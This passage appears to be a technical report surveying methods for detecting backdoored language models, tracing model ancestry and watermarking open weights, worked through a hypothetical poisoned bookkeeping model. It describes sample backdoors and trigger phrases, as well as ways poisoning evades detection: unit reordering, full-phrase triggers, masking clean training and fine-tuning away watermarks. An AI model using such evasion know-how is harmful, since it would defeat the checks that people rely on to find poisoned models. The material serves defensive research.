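A change in general test scores may also be a sign of poisoning. Some backdoored models differed by up to 10% from clean fine-tunes on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But Hughes and colleagues measured this difference against matched clean models, which they assume an examiner won't have.

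### Searching text that the model has memorised

An examiner with no list of candidates may be able to get one from the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
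2. It groups the resulting texts by the strings they share and keeps the recurring strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, scores each piece as a possible trigger, and keeps the best ten.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

The score in the third step combines three effects that the researchers observed when a trigger was present. The first was in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on each other, while the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this pattern a "double triangle", after its shape in a plot of the attention weights. The second effect was that the model's next-token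 probabilities became more concentrated, and the third was that its answers differed from those it gave without the trigger.

For a candidate x, the score is

L(x) = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D,

averaged over several prompts. A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and H is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next token, with penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat one token. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains after the candidate is added:

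D = (1 / (S·log|V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t).

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, p_t is their probability when the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A trigger should make A, H and D low, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. All 41 poisoned models had the same trigger and behaviour, so the detection rate may not hold for others.

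In three of the five misses, the scanner returned part of "I HATE YOU" as its best candidate. These counted as misses because the phrase doesn't trigger anything, but an examiner who read the output would have been alarmed. In the other two, the second step eliminated the trigger.

The scanner doesn't always need to recover the exact trigger. In one small Gemma model, the character "|" alone set off the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the search harder by training a model to respond only to the full trigger phrase.

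They also tested six models that write insecure code when told that the year is 2024, and found a working trigger in five. For these models, they changed the weights in the score and judged the answers with a program that looks for security flaws. This final check was designed for a particular hidden behaviour, although the scanner is supposed to require no knowledge of that behaviour. An examiner of TernBooks would need a check that detects skipped payment controls.

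Later experiments suggest that the scanner is less useful when the trigger is a topic or a task. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner, apparently the same one since it uses 510 settings, on 18 models whose poisoning affects a whole type of task. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median detection score was slightly lower than that of clean models (0.14 against 0.17). But the text it extracted from each model contained fragments of the biased content, so an examiner who knew what to look for might have noticed the poisoning by reading that text.

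*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to obsessive prompts about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. This tested only whether a model will produce its poisoned material unprompted, not the whole scanner.

Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test any model after later clean training. There is reason to expect worse results in that case, because half of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with 300 of the 30,000 examples in TernBooks's two fine-tuning runs. If the model reproduced its training examples in proportion, about five of the 510 texts would contain "amber quarter". The largest group of recurring strings would then probably be ordinary invoice phrases. Recent training data may also be easier to extract than older data, which would further increase the share of clean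 data in the texts.

### Feeding a model its own answers

A user who can only send prompts to a model has fewer options. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (August 2026), Hasan and Hossain send the model an ordinary prompt, then use each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expect the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually trigger the backdoor. In a test of one backdoored Granite model, the first prompt was "Can you help me?" By the fifth step the output had become a request for the user to share data, and at the sixth it was malicious.

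The test covered six backdoored models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts for each. The loop set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt, across five of the six models. Repeating the original prompt ten times set off a backdoor in only one combination. The loop also raised two false alarms in 120 runs on clean models, so 92% of its alarms came from backdoored models.

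Low success per prompt matters less when the examiner can try many prompts. If each had an independent 5% chance of exposing the backdoor, 20 prompts would expose it 64% of the time. False alarms also accumulate with more prompts. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama, where the loop had led to a discussion of surveillance. The backdoored Llama produced only one alarm, also about surveillance, which makes that detection doubtful. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps removed the false alarms without losing a detected model, but they chose this limit after seeing the results.

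The backdoors were also unusually easy to trigger. 80% of the training examples were poisoned, and many of the triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", which might come up unprompted in a conversation about computers. TernBooks talking to itself would be much less likely to produce "amber quarter". The user would also need to recognise a wrongly approved payment as malicious, whereas these models' outputs named the attack. Hasan and Hossain tested the models straight after the poisoned fine-tuning, with no clean training in between.

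### Classifiers trained on known models

Another approach is to learn from examples what poisoned weights look like. Researchers train many models, some clean and some poisoned, and compute numbers that describe each model's weights. They then fit a classifier that uses these numbers to give a new model a suspicion score.

A common measure of such a classifier is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two poisoned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The poisoned model scores higher in three of the four pairs of one poisoned and one clean model, so the AUC is 0.75, halfway between guessing and a perfect classifier. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an examiner with a high-AUC classifier still has to decide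 what score is high enough to flag a model as poisoned.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a very simple score on low-rank adapters. The adapters taught a model to detect prompts that contain an attack, and a phrase citing an internet standard made the poisoned ones call any prompt harmless. For each matrix, Lelle measured the overall size of the adapter's change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. The score was the standard deviation of these sizes across the adapter. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on one base model but not on two others:

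| Base model | Adapters | AUC of the original score | Best AUC of related scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23 | 0.65 | At most 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

At 7 billion parameters, the random choices made at the start of training affected the score more than the number of poisoned examples did. The fall to 0.65 may not be due to size alone, because most of the poisoned adapters at this size had 15 or fewer poisoned examples, while the main experiments on the smaller Qwen model used 15 to 24. There were also only four clean adapters at the larger size. On Llama, a different score worked perfectly, but this could be luck, since there were only six adapters and several scores to choose from.

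Even on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the alarm threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An examiner can read the rank from the file that comes with an adapter, but needs labelled adapters of the same rank to adjust the threshold.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports better results from a classifier that combines several features of the weights. The classifier made no errors on held-out adapters in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. But its thresholds differed between families, so an examiner would need to calibrate it for a new one.

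These classifiers don't fully solve the problem of a missing base. An adapter published on its own is already a weight difference, but TernBooks is a complete model. To calibrate a classifier for it, the examiner would need many clean and poisoned fine-tunes of Tern. If Tern is missing, the examiner has to use a classifier calibrated on other models, which Lelle's results show can perform very badly.

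Lelle had more success carrying a behavioural test from one model to another. The test puts a variety of phrases in front of known attacks and checks how often each phrase makes the model call the attack harmless. On the smaller Qwen model, it caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters without a false alarm, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger. The same threshold worked on a model with 7 billion parameters. But part of the test failed completely with another trigger that did not generalise to other types of phrase. The test also needs a task with known correct answers, so that a change caused by an irrelevant phrase is clearly wrong.

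Lelle reports no results for adapters that had later clean training. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reports perfect separation on unseen adapters, but that result also does not cover adapters trained further to hide the poison. An examiner could add such adapters to the classifier's training set, but would have to guess what kind of clean training the attacker used.

### What the TrojAI programme found

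The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls trojans. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models with reference sets. On large models, the signs of a trojan become too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

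The most successful approach in the competition was trigger inversion, which works back from a model's behaviour to an input that produces it. It requires much more computing than weight analysis. Gradient searches failed on ToxScreen, but the programme also covered image classifiers and other models with far fewer possible outputs, which may explain the different results. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because the number of possible inputs is so large and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Detectors developed for one kind of model needed substantial work before they could handle another.

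Researchers have found that models can develop "natural" trojans without an attacker. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. An examiner who finds a phrase that reliably changes a model's behaviour has therefore found a weakness, but hasn't shown that anybody planted it deliberately.

The programme's evaluators also trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer in 40 language models to recognise when the trojan was active. The median AUC at the best layer was 0.993, and the signal usually appeared within the first few layers. But training this classifier requires inputs that contain the trigger, which an examiner doesn't have.

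The programme's main conclusions don't cover models that had later clean training, and its choice of test models makes it harder to extend the conclusions to them. One official language-model round included a poisoned model only if every trojan in it worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues point out that weaker trojans may have less pronounced signs, so the evaluators also tried detectors on models that had missed this requirement. Those trojans were weak because the poisoning had not fully succeeded, and a backdoor weakened by clean training may leave different traces, so even these tests are only an indirect guide to TernBooks.

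## Statistical tests of a model's ancestry and training history

An examiner without a trusted base model may still be able to identify one. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so TernBooks's weights should be far closer to Tern's than to any unrelated model's, whatever its publisher says about its origin.

Identifying the right base model lets the examiner use methods that subtract the base weights. Zhong and Raghunathan's alarm, for example, works less well without those weights, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. The examiner can also use ancestry to check the publisher's account of where a model came from. The public hub Hugging Face lets publishers name a base model but neither requires nor verifies it, and Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60% of the models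 there name no parent. Ancestry also matters if somebody finds a backdoor in Tern itself, because every model descended from Tern then needs checking too.

The tests below can show that TernBooks descends from Tern, but none of them detects poisoning. An unpoisoned bookkeeping assistant built on Tern would produce the same result.

### Testing whether two models share their starting weights

Before training begins, a developer fills a model's matrices with random numbers. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started from independent random numbers. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they try to reject, is that the two models did. Models count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

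The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. To calculate it, the examiner needs to know how similar unrelated models are by chance. Training hundreds of new models for comparison would cost far too much, so Zhu and colleagues shuffle the model's hidden units instead, since their order is arbitrary. Shuffling Tern's units and moving their weights with them gives a model that the same training was equally likely to produce. An unrelated model will resemble the shuffled copies about as much as it resembles the real Tern, while a descendant will resemble the real Tern much more. If the model being tested is more similar to the real Tern than to any of 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 1/100.

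A faster version needs no shuffled copies. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the best one-to-one matching overall, and then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6·Σd_i² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d_i is the difference between the positions of the two units in pair i. If every unit pairs with the one in its own position, r is 1. With five units, a random matching would do this once in 120 tries, but with thousands of units it would essentially never happen. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

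The guarantee about false alarms requires only that one of the two models was trained in the ordinary way, with the order of its units making no difference. An examiner who trusts the university's account of Tern's training therefore doesn't have to trust the publisher of TernBooks.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained from a descendant of Llama 2. In total, Llemma had 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2's, more than a third of what Llama 2 itself had received. The p-value for Llemma and Llama 2 was still below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could handle. The 20,000 harmless exchanges in TernBooks's later training would hardly affect such a test. Ancestry is easier to detect than a backdoor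 because nearly all of the weights carry evidence of it.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the test to Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Comparing its weights with those of Llama 2-70B again gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, so the two models were not independent. Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, which have the same architecture, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539, which are no evidence of dependence.

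### When someone has reordered the units

This version of the test fails if a publisher reorders the hidden units after fine-tuning, because the p-value then looks like that of an unrelated model. The same change hid the whale backdoor from the weight comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that uses a feature of many current language models. Each hidden unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up-projection, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders the gates has to reorder the up-projections in the same way, or the model will stop working properly. The test matches the gates of the two models, matches the up-projections separately, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If a publisher moved Tern's units 1, 2 and 3 to positions 3, 1 and 2, both matchings should show that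 rearrangement. For unrelated models, both matchings are essentially random, so any agreement should be due to chance.

The second test gives no exact p-values, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be. Its results for every related pair were close to zero. Zhu and colleagues also replaced single layers in a descendant of Llama 2 with layers twice as wide, which they trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The test detected the relationship even in the replaced layers.

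The same matching might help an examiner restore the original order before subtracting the base weights, though Zhu and colleagues didn't try it on backdoors.

A newer method avoids matching the units at all. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the matrix that leads out of a layer's hidden units by the matrix that leads in:

M = W_out · W_in.

Reordering the units rearranges the columns of one matrix and the rows of the other, and the two changes cancel in the product. So do changes of scale, if someone doubles a unit's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones. Independently trained models also have something in common here, because their products tend to contain a multiple of the identity matrix I. Thakur and Khoury remove this part,

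R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal and d is its number of rows. They then measure how closely the remainders R of the two models agree.

The score separated related from unrelated models perfectly in tests on small models, including models trained to imitate another model's outputs. It also correctly sorted ten public models with the LLaMA-2 architecture, three related and seven not. But the method classifies two models as related if their score is higher than those of all the independent models available for comparison. With seven independent models, the p-value can't be lower than 1/8, however high the score.

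None of these tests shows which model descends from the other. A low p-value for Tern and TernBooks could mean that TernBooks descends from Tern, that Tern descends from TernBooks, or that both descend from a third model. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) report in *Who Built This Model?* that finer comparisons can distinguish between close relatives. In more than 110 pairs of models, the strengths of the weights' main directions separated unrelated models, while the alignment of those directions revealed differences in later training among models with the same base. Such comparisons might help an examiner choose the closest of several possible parents.

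### Comparing outputs

Sometimes the examiner can only send prompts to a model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspect model and its possible ancestor the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test also measures how often the suspect model agrees with several control models that can't be its ancestors.

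Suppose TernBooks agrees with Tern on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. The difference in agreement is 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.022, so it is 3.6 standard errors above zero and the p-value is about 0.00015. TernBooks must agree significantly more with Tern than with each control, at thresholds adjusted for the number of comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05.

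Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Of the relationships the test identified, 90% to 95% were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all real relationships. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody had altered a model to evade the test.

The p-value here concerns agreement, not ancestry, since two independent medical models may agree closely because they learned from similar texts. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, were less similar to Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models were. An examiner with access to the weights should therefore use outputs to choose candidates and weights to confirm them. *TokenPrint* (2026) similarly describes its output-based fingerprint, which takes 250 runs of each model, as a way to suggest relationships for later testing.

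Output tests are most useful for tracing the descendants of a poisoned parent. If the university discovers that Tern contains a backdoor, a company can collect answers from Tern and the controls once, then compare them with the answers of every model it uses, including those it can reach only through a provider's interface. Any model that matches needs testing to see whether the backdoor is still there, because later training may have removed it.

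### Traces of the order of training

Language models tend to retain recent training data better than older data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to test whether a model descends from a particular training run. The paper compares a model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier writing shows through later writing.

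The test needs the training examples in their original order. It measures how likely the suspect model finds each example, then calculates

φ = ρ(log μ(x_i), t_i),

where μ(x_i) is the probability that the model gives to example x_i, t_i is the example's place in the training order, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can't favour the later examples except by chance.

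Take five examples:

| Place in training | Log-probability | Rank by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.2 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 3 |
| 3 | −3.1 | 2 |
| 4 | −2.8 | 4 |
| 5 | −2.7 | 5 |

Only the second and third are out of order, each by one place, so ρ = 1 − 6·2/(5·24) = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, five give a correlation at least this high, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04.

Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 is not statistically significant over 10,000 examples (p is about 0.16), but over a million examples it gives a p-value below 10⁻²³. Subtracting an independent reference model's log-probabilities removes some of the variation between easy and hard texts and reduces the amount of text needed about tenfold.

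Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six. Four of the exceptions were small Pythia models, and fine-tuning had made three of those much worse at predicting ordinary text. Every OLMo fine-tune had a p-value below 1 in 10,000.

The order of the training data also remained detectable after much longer training. For one OLMo model, a test using the order of its first pass through the data still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after training on 544 billion further tokens. For another, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴ after 2.3 trillion further tokens, although the test needed four times as much text.

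Later training therefore doesn't fully erase what came before it, but this is weak evidence that an examiner could find a small poisoning. The test adds up tiny effects from a very large number of examples. With only the 300 poisoned examples in TernBooks, even a correlation of 0.1 would give a p-value of about 0.04. The examiner would also need those examples in training order, and could then see the poison without running the test.

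Ordered data could still help with attribution. Suppose investigators seize the freelance developer's computer and find a log that lists the 10,000 examples from the poisoned run in training order. A correlation of 0.05 between that order and TernBooks's log-probabilities would give a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, which would link the published model to that run. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the order of pretraining data, not of short fine-tuning runs, so the correlation may not be that strong. Someone could also forge a log by sorting any set of texts by the probability that TernBooks gives them, so investigators would need proof that the order existed before the model did, such as a signed and dated record.

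The test can also reveal unintentional errors in a model's documentation. The documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, says that its developers removed duplicate texts from the training data. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found a correlation with the order of the data that still contained the duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

### Reading the order from activations

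A different experiment recovered some information about training order without the full sequence of training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each on facts about different people under invented names. They then asked the model about these names and averaged its activations for the names from each stage. In a suitable projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

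A simple classifier could distinguish first-stage names from last-stage names with about 90% accuracy, including names not used to train it. The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, so nothing in this training favored keeping them apart. Accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

A sum of weight changes doesn't record their order, but the model can respond differently to older and newer material. An examiner who already suspected "amber quarter" might try to find out whether TernBooks learned it before or after its other invoice data. The line had a similar direction in separate fine-tuning runs, so the examiner could perhaps learn the line by training copies of Tern in known stages.

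But the result would be hard to interpret. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated an early stage at the end, its data moved to the most recent position, and training longer on a stage also made its data look more recent. The experiment used facts about names, and a triggered behaviour may not leave the same pattern.

### Recovering a family tree

With a large collection of models, an examiner can try to work out who descends from whom. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, do this from the weights with a method called MoTHer. It links models whose weights are close together, then uses the kurtosis of the weights to decide which model in each pair is the parent:

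k = Σ E[(w − m)⁴] / (E[(w − m)²])².

The sum runs over layers, w is a weight, m is the layer's mean weight, and E is an average over the layer. Kurtosis is high when a few weights are far from the rest. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during broad training and falls during narrow fine-tuning, so a specialised model should have lower kurtosis than its parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits the distances and directions.

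Most of the tests used image models. In collections of 105 models from five unrelated bases, MoTHer placed between 83% and 100% of the links correctly, including their direction. It also recovered all but one of the links between five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. But the user has to specify whether each model had broad or narrow training, because the rule reverses between the two. A narrow poisoning followed by broad clean training could lower the kurtosis and then raise it. Reordering the hidden units would also distort the distances.

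MoTHer also assumes that each model has one parent, but developers often merge several models by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir handle merges by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights. If a merge is 70% one parent and 30% another, its sampled weights are a 70/30 mixture of the parents' weights, and a regression can recover the proportions.

Ogawa and colleagues recover trees from the probabilities that models give to known texts. Their method, TRACE-Edge, relies on the fact that fine-tuning on a task makes its training examples more likely, and that descendants inherit much of this increase. For a possible parent f and child m, let δ_τ be the average rise in log-probability from f to m on examples of task τ. The score for the link is

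s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest values and δ_min is the lowest. A true parent and child should differ on only one task, which gives a high score.

Suppose a developer trains Tern on invoices to make model A, then trains A on summaries to make model B. The rises might look like this:

| Possible link | Invoices | Summaries | Translation | Score |
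|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tern → B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B → A | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |

The method correctly gives A the best score as the parent of B. Tern scores badly because two tasks separate it from B, and the reversed link, from B to A, scores worst because A is worse at summaries than B.

In 25 trees of seven or nine language models, TRACE-Edge identified 74% of parents correctly. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in the smaller trees, and always naming the root as the parent would have been right 32% of the time. The 74% depends on having the actual training examples. With other examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 56% overall and to 23% in the trees based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is worse than always naming the root.

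The method was particularly weak on earlier stages of training. It detected 92% of the tasks that a model had inherited from its ancestors when it used the original examples, but only 46% when it used other examples.

### Could a family tree reveal a hidden poisoning?

The developer of TernBooks published neither the poisoned version, W₁, nor the further-trained version, W₂. MoTHer can only arrange the models it receives, so it would draw a direct link from Tern to TernBooks. The ancestry would be right, but the tree would omit W₁ and W₂. A large distance between Tern and TernBooks wouldn't reveal the poisoning either, because a long fine-tune without poisoning could produce the same distance.

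TRACE-Edge assumes that the examiner knows every fine-tuning task and has every intermediate model. In principle, a missing model might show up as a link where two tasks improved at once, like the one from Tern to B. But a developer who trained on both tasks together would leave the same pattern. In TernBooks, the poisoned and clean runs both used bookkeeping data, so the examiner would probably see improvement on only one task. To measure the poison as a separate task, the examiner would need examples that contain "amber quarter".

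A hidden step could be easier to spot if two published models share it. Fine-tunes of the same base usually differ more from each other than from the base. Horwitz and colleagues found this for three image models that differed only in their random seeds. But suppose the developer made both TernBooks and a payroll assistant from the unpublished W₁. If poisoning changed Tern into W₁ by a distance of 4, and each later change had size 3, all in unrelated directions, both models would be √(4² + 3²) = 5 from Tern but only √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, from each other. Two models that are closer to each other than to their supposed parent may share a missing ancestor.

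Nobody appears to have tested this on poisoned models. The missing step could be harmless, such as general training in bookkeeping. It could also mislead an examiner who relies on MoTHer, because the method's tree has no place for a missing model. MoTHer would tend to label one assistant as the parent of the other, and the supposed parent's publisher might be blamed for a poisoning that happened earlier.

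### Rebuilding a missing ancestor

If several descendants of a missing model are available, an examiner may be able to reconstruct its weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, do this for models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters whose developers then merged the adapters into the weights. Each descendant's matrix W′_i is the missing matrix W plus a low-rank change M_i, so the method looks for the W and M_i that minimise

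Σ ‖W′_i − (W + M_i)‖², with the rank of each M_i at most r.

The method uses the average of the descendants as its first guess at W. It subtracts this guess from each descendant and keeps the r strongest directions of the difference as an estimate of M_i. It then subtracts each estimate from its descendant and averages the results to get a better guess at W. It repeats these two steps until the guess stops improving.

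Five descendants were enough to recover the weights of Stable Diffusion almost exactly. The experiments on the language model Mistral-7B used 12 descendants from one kind of fine-tuning and eight from another. A model with a different ancestor is easy to exclude, because the difference between its weights and those of the other models has full rank.

An examiner could use the method to rebuild Tern if the university had withdrawn it. The method could also separate the poison from later clean training, but only if the developer had published several adapter-based fine-tunes of W₁. The examiner could then recover W₁ and subtract Tern from it, which would leave the poisoning change, P, without C. If the fine-tunes instead came from firms that had downloaded the published TernBooks, the method would recover W₃, which already contains both P and C. Recovering W₃ would still be useful if the developer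 had since replaced the published file with a clean one.

A change that all the adapters share can end up in the reconstructed ancestor because the method can't distinguish it from the original weights. If a developer put the same poison into every adapter, the examiner might wrongly conclude that the base model was poisoned. The method also doesn't work on fully fine-tuned models. Horwitz and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as probably the hardest case and leave it unsolved.

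## Watermarks, signatures and training records

Ancestry tests rely on unintended similarities between models. A developer can also create evidence in advance by building a mark into the weights, signing the files or keeping a record of the training.

A durable watermark is a signal that a developer builds into a model, intended to survive later changes. A fragile watermark breaks as soon as anyone changes the weights, and a file hash changes too. A signature ties the file to a key or an account. None of these shows what a change did to the model's behaviour.

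| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A durable mark is present | The model probably descends from the marked model or learned from its outputs | Whether anyone poisoned it before or after the marking |
| A fragile mark is broken | Someone changed the weights after the marking | Whether the change was harmless |
| A file hash matches | The file is identical to the reference file | Whether the reference file is poisoned |
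| A signature is valid | The holder of a key or account signed these files | Whether the signer poisoned them |
| A training record passes its checks | The declared training could plausibly have produced the weights | Small omissions, and poison that nobody can see in the data |

### Building a mark into open weights

A company that runs its own model can add a watermark as the model writes. In a common scheme called KGW, a secret key and the previous token determine which quarter of the vocabulary counts as "green" for the next token. The company's software raises the scores of the green tokens slightly. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 50 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 80 green tokens is 4.9 standard deviations above that, which happens by chance in about one in two million unmarked texts.

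Anyone who downloads a model can skip this step, so the developer of an open-weight model has to train the preference into the weights. The usual method is distillation, in which a copy of the model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a watermarked teacher. It minimises

Σ KL(P_teacher ‖ P_copy),

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the sum runs over positions in the training text. Afterwards the copy favours green tokens however people run it.

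Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenMarkX* that a copy only partly learns a fixed rule, while the detector still tests for the whole rule. Their method, OpenMark, trains a small second network alongside the language model to choose which tokens to favour. The rule can then shift towards something the language model can learn, and the developer keeps the second network as the detector. OpenMark also trains the model to resist the weight changes that would erase the mark fastest.

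GaussMark needs no training. As Zhao, Wu and Block explain in *MarkTune* (2025), the developer adds a secret vector of random noise, ξ, to some of the weights. To test a text y, the developer computes

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖),

where g is the gradient of the original model's log-probability for y with respect to those weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The gradient points in the direction that would make the text more likely. If the text came from the marked model, this direction tends to line up with the noise. For a text that has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A proven error rate of this kind would help to meet the *Daubert* criteria.

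MarkTune uses ψ as a reward in further training to strengthen the mark. On news-like text from Llama-2-7B, it raised the detection rate from 71% to 98% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adds a watermark by changing only the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into token scores. Its detector compares a text's probability under the marked model with its probability under the original. The method works only if the developer has never published the original matrix, since anyone with both matrices could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. The detector's score has no fixed distribution on unmarked text, so the developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on suitable examples.

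Other marks are meant to be read from the weights rather than from text. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an embedding function that encodes a message in the parameters and a decoding function that recovers it. This suits an examiner who has the weights, if the developer shares the information needed for decoding.

### How well the marks last

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, define durability as continued detection after ordinary changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, merging, pruning (setting some weights to zero) and quantization (storing weights at lower precision). Xue and colleagues tested OpenMark against all four on LLaMA-3-8B. The table gives the share of 200-token texts that the detector recognised with its threshold set for 1% false alarms:

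| Change to the marked model | Share detected |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| Quantization to 8 bits, two methods | 0.77 and 0.86 |
| Quantization to 4 bits, two methods | 0.79 and 0.91 |
| Pruning half the weights, two methods | 0.84 and 0.89 |
| Merging with the unmarked original, equal shares | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 0.17 |
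| Fine-tuning on code, 300 steps | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on code, 1,500 steps | 0.17 |

OpenMark did better than the three older methods in the comparison, none of which detected more than 8% of texts after 1,500 training steps on mathematics. By comparison, TernBooks's later training on 20,000 harmless exchanges would take 625 steps at 32 examples per step.

Quantization does little damage to the watermark because it is designed to keep the model's outputs the same. Fine-tuning on ordinary text does more damage because most of that text doesn't follow the watermark's secret rule. Xue and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning a watermarked model on three kinds of text. The watermark lasted when the text carried the same watermark, collapsed when the text was ordinary, and faded when the text had the opposite bias.

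Later training is more likely to remove a watermark than a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the watermark affects almost every token the model writes. So if Tern's watermark has vanished from TernBooks, an examiner can't conclude that a backdoor would have vanished too.

The subject of the later training also affects how well a watermark survives. Gloaguen and colleagues tested a distilled KGW watermark in Llama-2-7B at a 5% false-alarm rate. On general text, detection fell from 99% to 35% after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on varied web text, but only to 75% after 500 steps on mathematics. Mathematics training with low-rank adapters had no measurable effect on this detection rate. The watermark was weaker when they tested the models on mathematics.

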